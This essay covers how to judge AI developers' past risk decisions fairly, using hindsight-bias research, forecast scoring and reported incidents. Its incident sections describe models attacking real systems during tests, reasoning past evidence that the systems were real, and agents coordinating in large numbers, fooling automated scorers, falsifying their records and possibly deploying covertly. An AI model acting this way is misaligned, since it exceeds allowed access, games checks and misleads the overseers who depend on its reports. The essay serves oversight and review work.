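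The January incident also bears on the February ratings because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the sabotage rating focused on. That version broke into outside systems after it found that it could not abort its task. Anthropic already had the transcript when it published the sabotage rating. The transcript might not have changed the result, since the model was unfinished and was not trying to undermine Anthropic. But a reviewer asking whether the rating was reasonable should count the transcript as evidence that was available to Anthropic.

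### Two explanations of the same behaviour

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test. Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that those systems were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

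By August 31, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it explained more fully on September 9. The first alignment problem was biased reasoning, in which the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic added that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written.

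Anthropic changed its mind because of a set of experiments. In July, it had mostly read the models' written reasoning and taken it at face value. For the September assessment, researchers edited the evidence shown to the models and reran them from chosen points in the transcripts. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had been acting on an honest mistake, weaker evidence should have changed its behaviour more.

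The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something about pursuing the task for so long had distorted its reading. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly supported this explanation.

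The reruns also cast doubt on the most reassuring part of the July account, the newest model's decision to stop its attack. When researchers restarted the model from various points in its run, it continued attacking on most attempts, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had warned in July against reading too much into three isolated cases, but it had still listed this one among its grounds for "cautious optimism". Better evidence of progress came from a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two later models did so about 30% of the time. The later models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave on real systems.

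In Anthropic's favour, it had spent only a week on the July explanation, wanted to warn people quickly, and promised to correct the post if its understanding changed. But the post itself reported that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and had then talked itself into believing the internet was fake. That should have made Anthropic doubt the model's stated beliefs. It could have disclosed the break-ins just as quickly and said that it did not yet know why the models had kept going.

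More contrary evidence came on August 4, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. The actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain the model's actions.

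By then Anthropic had given its first explanation in more than a blog post. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, including that Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did, and later walked this back. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

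In its September account, Anthropic kept some of its July conclusions. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. It still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. But it revised its view of how much harm biased reasoning and recklessness can do. It had described milder forms of both in earlier publications, and its checks before release had not detected anything this severe.

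OpenAI went through a similar change after the Hugging Face intrusion, which it first saw mainly as a security issue. Two cases are not many, but a developer might see such an incident as a security issue first because a misconfigured network is a familiar problem that engineers can fix within days, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably fix a model that reasons its way past a warning. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

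### METR and the research rating

Outsiders looked most closely at February's "very low" rating for automated research, the danger that AI could advance science and technology faster than society can cope with. In March, METR reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the research rating. The rating is probably correct, although the argument for it was weak.

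Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was nearly zero. Fifteen people chose "Unlikely", but their answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

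Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also objected to following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, since employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think there was strong pressure in this case, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

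Staff read in the survey's introduction that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead people to give lower estimates. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "below 1%".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without any credible report that it was automating an important field of research. Much of that evidence did not exist in February. METR used it to judge whether the rating was accurate, but assessed Anthropic's reasoning on the case Anthropic had presented. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one allowing for Anthropic's expected corrections, so the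 miscounted survey answer remained on the record.

METR also objected in May to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, because an AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. By August, Anthropic was using a threshold that addressed this objection. It would be crossed if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reported that its own research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

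METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning, and had planned to have several stronger protections in place by the time its models crossed it, including comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and a major research effort on security. Based on the August report, thezvi did not think Anthropic was close to finishing them. If the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, those protections were already overdue.

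## How can a reviewer judge a past decision without hindsight?

METR set later evidence aside when it assessed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. That is the right approach, but it is hard to follow. Studies by psychologists since the 1970s have found that when people try to judge the past as if they did not know how it turned out, they mostly fail and don't notice.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

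*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. In all 24 comparisons across several such events, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher average probability than students who had not. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points.

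The students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was. Students who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A reviewer searching an old file for warning signs does much the same task, and knowing the outcome will affect which facts look like warnings.

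Fischhoff then told 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when a third set of students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome. Reviewers who promise to ignore the outcome will therefore probably fail. People's memory of their own predictions is also unreliable. In a related study, people estimated what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

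The 10.8 figure deserves some caution. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper, with 890 participants, and two failures. But the case for hindsight bias no longer depends on that paper. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and reported a small effect, with a correlation of 0.17. That converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses nearly agree.

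Even a modest shift can reverse a verdict when the decision depends on a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator through the winter to prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The rest heard the same evidence at a trial, after the city had declined and a flood had come. Only 24% of the students at the hearing would have hired the operator, but 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not doing so.

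Kamin and Rachlinski concede that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. The experiment does not show which group judged the risk more accurately. But it suggests that if a developer takes a risk most people would have accepted and it goes wrong, most people may blame the developer.

### Marking down the unlucky

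Hindsight bias makes the harm seem more likely than it was. Outcome bias can make a decision seem worse after a bad outcome, even when everyone agrees on how likely that outcome was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 20 students about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students asked whether outcomes ought to count said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

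Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The bias again appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count, but this time those people were a minority. When participants rated whether the outcome should count, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the average was above 4. A developer therefore can't assume its reviewers agree that outcomes should not count, and should reach agreement with them on this before they open the file.

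Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They had written a second version of each case that kept the care the same but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury became permanent and rose by 28 when it became temporary. This is probably the closest experiment to a developer's own review, because experts judged their colleagues' work from a written file, by their own sense of what was reasonable.

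A newer experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found the same thing among 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands. They rated identical reasoning 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Their criticism was also about twice as likely as their praise to be specific, so a harsh review can look better supported than a lenient one of the same work.

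### Which remedies help

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field. Asking people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers have also failed. In the drawbridge experiment, the judge reminded some students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of every way events might have gone differently. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no reminder.

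Making reviewers argue for outcomes that did not happen seems to work better. Roese and Vohs (2012) describe an experiment in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then gave a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. The students in the drawbridge trial only had to imagine alternatives, which may be why the exercise did not help them. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

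Reviewers can probably reduce hindsight bias only modestly. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies, although their average may combine arguing for alternative outcomes with remedies that don't work. Expertise helps mainly in fields with quick, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting, and people who rate catastrophic risks from AI get almost no such feedback.

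### Four meanings of "available at the time"

Even an unbiased reviewer needs to know what information to judge by. When OpenAI defended its test restrictions by its understanding "at the time", it left open whose understanding counted and how hard those people should have looked for more. The phrase can cover four different things:

- **What the decider knew:** everything that the person who made the decision had seen or heard by then.
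- **What the organisation knew:** everything that any of its staff knew or its systems had recorded by then, whether or not it reached the decider.
- **What the organisation could have learned cheaply:** whatever a further check would have revealed, provided that the check looked worth its cost beforehand.
- **What nobody could have known:** everything else, including the outcome.

In an invented example, a manager decides on March 3 to let an AI agent work on one customer's computers for 20 days. The manager has estimated a 1% chance that the agent will destroy the customer's records in that time. The agent has already completed 2,000 simulated working days without deleting anything, and even one deletion in those days would have suggested a risk of about 1% over 20 days. On the ninth day, the agent deletes the records, which costs $500,000.

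An engineer on another team had written in February that the agent sometimes deleted files when a disk was nearly full. The simulated computers all had plenty of disk space. A one-day test costing $1,000 would have shown that the agent nearly always deleted files when the disk was full. The customer's disk filled up because a supplier released a faulty update on the eighth day.

| Information that counts | What it adds | Verdict |
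|---|---|---|
| What the manager knew | 2,000 simulated days without a deletion | The estimate was sound and the approval reasonable. |
| What the company knew | The engineer's note | The estimate was too low. The trial was defensible only if the customer had backups. |
| What the company could have learned cheaply | The result of the $1,000 test | The trial should not have started until engineers had fixed the fault. |
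| What nobody could have known | The faulty update | The loss was almost certain from the eighth day, but nobody is at fault for failing to foresee the update. |

Reviewers will find nothing to fix if they consider only what the manager knew, and they will fix the wrong thing if they blame the manager for what the company didn't know. The note should have made the company less confident, but not necessarily led it to stop the trial. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded roughly the same about American estimates of Iraq's weapons, which he thought better analysis would have made less confident without necessarily reversing them.

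Hindsight can still affect how a reviewer applies the word "cheaply." American courts often treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Before March 3, the full-disk test might have been one of fifty possible tests, including ones for slow networks, wrong clocks and so on. If the 1% risk was spread evenly over all fifty, each $1,000 test would have prevented an expected loss of only $100. With the engineer's note, someone might reasonably have put a 4% chance on the full-disk problem alone, and the same test would have prevented an expected loss of $20,000. A reviewer who knows the outcome sees a single $1,000 test that would have saved $500,000, and will almost certainly call it cheap.

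Baron and Hershey point out that the complaint "they should have gathered more information" is just as true after a good outcome as after a bad one. A reviewer can check for hindsight by asking whether they would have demanded the same test if the trial had gone well.

Anthropic's search of its own test records, for example, quickly found the break-ins in July 2026, but by then OpenAI's disclosure had shown Anthropic what to look for. A fair reviewer would ask how many other searches would have looked equally worthwhile in April, when some of the evidence was already in the company's files. The review may still reflect badly on Anthropic, because its security drive that spring overlooked evaluations.

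### Rebuilding what people knew

A review should begin with a read-only copy of the messages, drafts, estimates, test results and alerts from before the outcome. Reviewers should make this copy before they interview anyone, so that witnesses' memories don't influence which documents are included. If the company relied on a monitoring tool, the copy should include the version it was using at the time.

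Next, the reviewer puts the evidence in order by date, recording when each item came into existence and when each decider first saw it. These dates can be weeks apart. OpenAI's incident-response leaders, for example, apparently still had not heard of the agents' message board weeks after another team saw it. Witnesses are a poor source for such dates. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched events unfold and repeatedly estimated how they would end. Participants later recalled the pattern of their growing confidence quite accurately, but placed it too early. A witness who says "we were worried by May" may not have become worried until June.

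Whoever builds the file also has to remove anything that reveals the outcome. Researchers who test AI forecasters on past events have the same problem. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that a harmless-looking search for analysis of a company's share price can return an article that states what the price later did. Its remedy was to check each retrieved passage for information from after the cut-off date. In a developer's files, the outcome is more likely to leak through later edits, file names and incident labels. The person who removes these clues has to know the outcome, so they should not be one of the blind reviewers.

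The file must also include the signals that pointed the other way. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. A practical rule is to include everything that reached the same people in the same period. For OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let a test continue, that would mean every alert the on-call staff handled that week. The staff's advice is easier to understand if several other alerts looked just as alarming, and much harder to defend if the alert about this test was the only one that showed agents getting around their isolation.

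Reviewers should read this file before they see any polished reconstruction. In another experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, a computer animation of a road accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text and a diagram.

### Comparing blind and informed reviewers

Some reviewers should then assess the file without knowing the outcome. Withholding the ending may not be enough, because a review usually means that something went wrong. As Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. The organiser can therefore mix in files on decisions that ended harmlessly. Another option is to give different reviewers different endings. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors a case, based on a real one, that ended in a suicide, a homicide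 or no incident.

Each blind reviewer should write down how likely the harm looked, two or three ways events might have gone, and whether the decision was reasonable. They should answer the last question separately for what the decider knew, what the organisation knew, and what the organisation could have learned with little effort. Medicine has working examples of this kind of blinding. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes case discussions where neither the students nor the experts leading them see the full case in advance, so the students can watch how experts reason before the experts know the answer.

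A second group assesses the same file with the outcome included, and the organiser compares the verdicts. If both groups fault the decision, hindsight is unlikely to be the reason. If only the informed group does, the difference is probably due to hindsight bias. However, the outcome may have led the informed reviewers to a fact that the blind reviewers overlooked. The blind group should then reconsider the decision with that fact pointed out, still without being told the outcome.

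Comparing blind and informed reviewers gives only a rough result when the groups are small. If 24% of blind reviewers and 57% of informed ones would fault a decision, as in the drawbridge experiment, then with three reviewers in each group, the informed group would be no harsher than the blind group nearly one time in three. Having the same people review a dozen decisions gives a much better estimate of how much knowing the outcome affects them.

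### When everyone knows the ending

Blinding reviewers to the outcome can work for a near miss that few people have heard about, but not in the ordinary way for the Hugging Face intrusion, because almost anyone qualified to judge it will have read about it. Courts face a similar difficulty. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn the outcome, but jurors would probably still guess that there had been an accident.

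A partial solution is to hide which decision belongs to the famous event. The organiser could show reviewers twenty alerts from several months, with the names changed, and ask which should have stopped a test. Some experts would still recognise the important one.

A language model can review a past decision without hindsight if its training ended before the event and it can't look up the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a newer model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work. The models' forecasts still benefited from later information, even though their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction. Fischhoff's students failed in much the same way. *Hindcast* (2026) describes a way of testing models on past questions that limits what they can retrieve to information from before a chosen date. It compares their forecasts with the prediction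 market price on that date, which is itself a human forecast made before the outcome. A developer could give a dated file to an older model in the same way. The older model would probably be a weaker judge than current ones, so its assessment should be only one of several that the developer considers.

The best evidence in a famous case may be an objection that someone wrote down before the event. In February 2026, critics argued that OpenAI's policy required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. They may have been wrong about the policy, but the July intrusion cannot have influenced their judgment.

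### People who chose not to look

A serious objection to judging people by what they knew is that it rewards ignorance. A manager who never reads the alerts can truthfully say they didn't know what was in them. If reviewers accept this, managers will learn to avoid receiving bad news.

The objection holds against a reviewer who considers only what the decider knew. But a reviewer can also judge the choice not to look, since that was a decision made on a particular date for particular reasons. If the manager in the invented case had read the engineer's note and refused to pay for the test, the refusal would have been unreasonable on March 3, whatever happened afterwards.

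Avoiding hindsight is harder when nobody made a choice, as when Anthropic left its contractors' platforms off the list of places where misuse might occur. The reviewer then has to go back to the last decision someone made, such as who would draw up the list and whether they would consult the people who ran those platforms. The reviewer may not find that anyone acted unreasonably, but will usually find a process the company can improve.

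The reply also depends on having records. Someone who avoided bad news on purpose may have taken care to leave no record of doing so. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the decider knew things the judge can't see, especially if the decider has a motive to mislead. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that courts have failed to consider this use of outcomes systematically. A developer has a strong claim to a review that ignores the outcome if it opens its records. If it withholds them, reviewers may reasonably count a bad outcome somewhat against it.

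### Admitting surprise

People rarely volunteer what they wrongly expected. But in August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an investigator in METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, published a list of five things she had been very wrong about when the inquiry began.

Cotra had assumed a few agents had escaped separately, but the investigators found that about 1,200 had been communicating and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She had seen reports that agents were leaving notes for each other, but assumed the reports were garbled or agents occasionally came across each other's files. The main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. She had thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their tests, but most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. She was also surprised that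 agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they tried to falsify the records of what they had done. The investigators discovered the falsification on the second-to-last day of their work.

Hindsight bias leads people to remember having expected what happened, so a memory of having been wrong is more believable than a memory of having been right. Cotra's account still warrants some caution, because her surprise supports her argument that the incident was a major warning, and because she wrote her list from memory after learning the answers.

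A dated note from before the inquiry could have recorded how many agents she expected and how confident she was, which would distinguish a firm belief from a loose guess. It could have shown whether she had any expectation about agents making sacrifices for one another, since on that point her list includes only what she found. It would also have included the expectations that proved correct, which a reviewer needs to judge how good her overall picture was.

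Cotra did record a new, dated forecast in the same post. She wrote that within six months the most advanced agents will likely be capable of establishing a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running covertly inside an AI company without its permission. From the end of February 2027, reviewers can compare that forecast with events without relying on anyone's memory, although a numerical probability would have been easier to score than "likely".

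## How can a reviewer tell a bad estimate from bad luck?

By the end of February 2027, it should be clearer whether Cotra was right that agents would likely be capable of a rogue deployment. That one result can make some estimates more plausible than others, but it will hardly show whether "likely" was a good estimate. How much it should change a reviewer's mind depends on how many similar forecasts the same people made and how those turned out.

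### One surprise and twenty quiet ratings

In an invented example, a developer has rated many dangers "very low", and a reviewer wants to know how often events with that rating happen. The reviewer considers two hypotheses, 1% of the time and 10% of the time, and at first thinks them equally likely. Then one of the events happens. This was ten times as probable under the 10% hypothesis, so the odds in favour of that hypothesis rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and the reviewer should now be about 91% sure of it.

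A reviewer who stops there ignores most of the evidence. Suppose the developer gave the same rating to twenty other dangers, and none of those events happened. The probability that none of the twenty would happen is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if the true rate is 1%, and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if it is 10%. Including them lowers the odds in favor of the 10% hypothesis from 10:1 to about 1.5:1, which leaves the reviewer 60% confident in it. One surprise in 21 ratings is therefore very weak evidence either way.

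The result also depends on how likely the reviewer thought the 10% hypothesis was beforehand. A reviewer who gave it only a 20% chance, perhaps because the staff had a good record, would raise that to 71% after the surprise and end at 27%.

This calculation treats the ratings as independent, but a developer's ratings seldom are. If the developer rated the same danger every few months and relied on the same safeguard each time, twenty quiet ratings might provide only as much evidence as about five independent ones. The reviewer who started undecided should then still be 86% sure of the 10% hypothesis. A quiet rating is also evidence only if somebody would have noticed the event. While Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running on its contractors' traffic, the absence of alerts from that traffic provided no evidence.

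Very small probabilities are much harder to check. A reviewer who starts undecided between a rate of 0.1% and one of 1% would need about 250 independent ratings without an event to favour the lower rate by ten to one. Anthropic's February report contained four ratings, so collecting that many would take about 16 years even with a new report every three months. A reviewer therefore has to judge ratings of catastrophic risk mainly by the reasoning behind them, but can compare the same people's forecasts of smaller, more frequent events with what happened.

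### Reviewing the quiet forecasts too

Reviewing only harmful events hides false alarms and can make sound estimates look careless. Suppose a developer's staff give each of 100 dangers a 5% chance of occurring, and five occur, exactly as many as the estimates imply. A reviewer who looks only at those five will see harms that were each rated at 5% and happened anyway, and may well conclude that the staff cannot judge risk.

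Reading the quiet files also helps the reviewer find causes. Suppose staff left a tester's objection unanswered in four of the five surprises, and the reviewer finds unanswered objections in 16 of 20 quiet files drawn at random from the 95. The habit is just as common where nothing went wrong, so it is worth fixing but probably doesn't explain the surprises. If only two of the 20 quiet files had contained an unanswered objection, the habit would be a likely cause.

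The sample of past forecasts has to be random, because staff who choose the files themselves may pick the ones that make them look good. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had an easier task when it reviewed its growth forecasts after the 2008 financial crisis, because countries publish growth figures in calm years as well as bad ones. An AI developer has to search for its forecasts that were not followed by a surprise.

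### Scoring a set of forecasts

The Brier score is a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. For each forecast, the reviewer takes the stated probability *f*, subtracts *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all *N* forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Calibration, by contrast, compares each stated probability with how often those events happened. Here are both for ten invented forecasts by a developer's staff:

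| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |

The squared errors add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Four of the ten events happened, so someone who had said 40% every time would have scored 0.24, only slightly worse. That person would also have been perfectly calibrated, but would have given no idea which events to worry about. So a reviewer should also look at discrimination, meaning how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

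Ten forecasts are too few to tell whether the staff were poorly calibrated or unlucky. Their probabilities were 10 points below the observed rate for the unlikely events and 20 points above it for the likely ones, but bad luck could easily explain both gaps. Even if the probabilities were exactly right, at least one of five 10% events would happen 41% of the time, and no more than three of five 80% events would happen 26% of the time.

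### Ratings in words

Nobody can calculate any of this for a rating of "low". People who act on verbal ratings can also misunderstand them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but their written report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

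Reviewers can't reliably turn vague wording into probabilities afterwards. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on a study that compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market, reports that when readers tried this, their numbers correlated strongly with their own personal forecasts. They may have been reading their own views into the reports. A reviewer who knows the outcome would probably do worse.

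A reviewer can score a rating only if it gives a range of probabilities, a time span, and an event that two people would recognise independently. The time span matters because a 1% risk each month is an 11% risk over a year. "The risk of sabotage is very low" could become "there is a less than 1% chance that, between March 1 and August 31, one of our models deliberately corrupts research data and the damage takes over a week to repair". That covers only a small part of what staff might mean by sabotage, so they would need several such statements.

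Developers have mostly avoided stating risks as numbers. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five developers' safety policies from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none provided for putting probabilities on anything. The three accept that outsiders would dispute any numbers a developer published, and think inviting such disputes is largely the point of publishing them. A reviewer can discover that an estimate of 2% was badly calibrated even if it was guesswork, which is the usual worry about such numbers. When Anthropic moved a rating from "very low" to "low", by contrast, outsiders could not tell how large the change was.

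A reviewer also can't score a forecast if the definition it depends on is dropped before the outcome is known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals, forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels in four areas. OpenAI then dropped one of the areas, persuasion, from its policy, so nobody could score those forecasts. The median forecasts for the other three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. The medians' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are very little evidence of forecasting skill.

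### Intelligence analysts who kept score

Routine scoring is feasible even for judgments about messy political events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts gave a numerical probability for most of their forecasts in the internal version of each report, but left these numbers out of the finished version. Two experts from outside the analysts' unit later recorded what had happened.

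The reports contained 2,315 forecasts that did not depend on some other event happening first. About 16% of these used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert into a number. About 20% of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. After excluding both groups and a few smaller ones, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts to score.

The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who knew only how often the events happened overall. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Treating their 75% as 90% and their 25% as 10% reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 5. However, the same correction would turn 10% into zero, which nobody should do with a possible catastrophe. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations to study their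 own record before adjusting their forecasts this way.

The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on difficult and important questions, perhaps because they had to defend their work to sceptical managers and officials. A developer's staff may instead face pressure to be overconfident. The analysts did not make policy, but a developer that rates a risk as high may have to delay its own product.

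Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, questioned how much the Canadian score proved. Over half of the forecasts had scored 0 or 0.01, so many of the questions may have been easy, just as weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St. Louis. Experts had also rated the questions' difficulty after the event, which can introduce hindsight bias. But a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for easy topics as the explanation. It took 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, converted them to numbers and scored them, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

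The Brier score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Tetlock and Mellers point out that nobody would praise an analyst whose only mistake was failing to foresee a world war. A developer could likewise have an excellent average score despite missing a severe harm, so a reviewer should examine forecasts about severe harms separately.

With enough forecasts, a reviewer can tell skill from luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament that scored more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. Individuals' skill was surprisingly consistent over time, which would be hard to explain by luck alone.

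### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

AI developers have few risk forecasts that have been scored against outcomes, but other people have scored many forecasts of AI capabilities. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI models' scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They were too optimistic about a test of recognizing deliberately altered images, expecting 70.4% when the best model scored 66.6%.

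The MATH result depended heavily on timing. The record score came out on the day the forecasts closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the researchers had published a day later, the same forecast would have been too high. The timing only partly excuses the forecasters, who had assigned almost no probability to a score near 50%.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, graded a personal forecast for the following year and the reasoning behind it. The MATH result fell near the middle of the predicted range, and most of the expected sources of improvement contributed. But Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. A reviewer who checked only the final number would have missed that mistake.

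A larger test began in 2022, when 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have an answer. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within about two years, contains more aggressive predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reviews the project's own early predictions from that scenario.

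| Graded by | Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Cost per kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | Superforecasters $4.50, specialists $3.50 | $7.50 |
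| Epoch AI | Best score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI | Best score on Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
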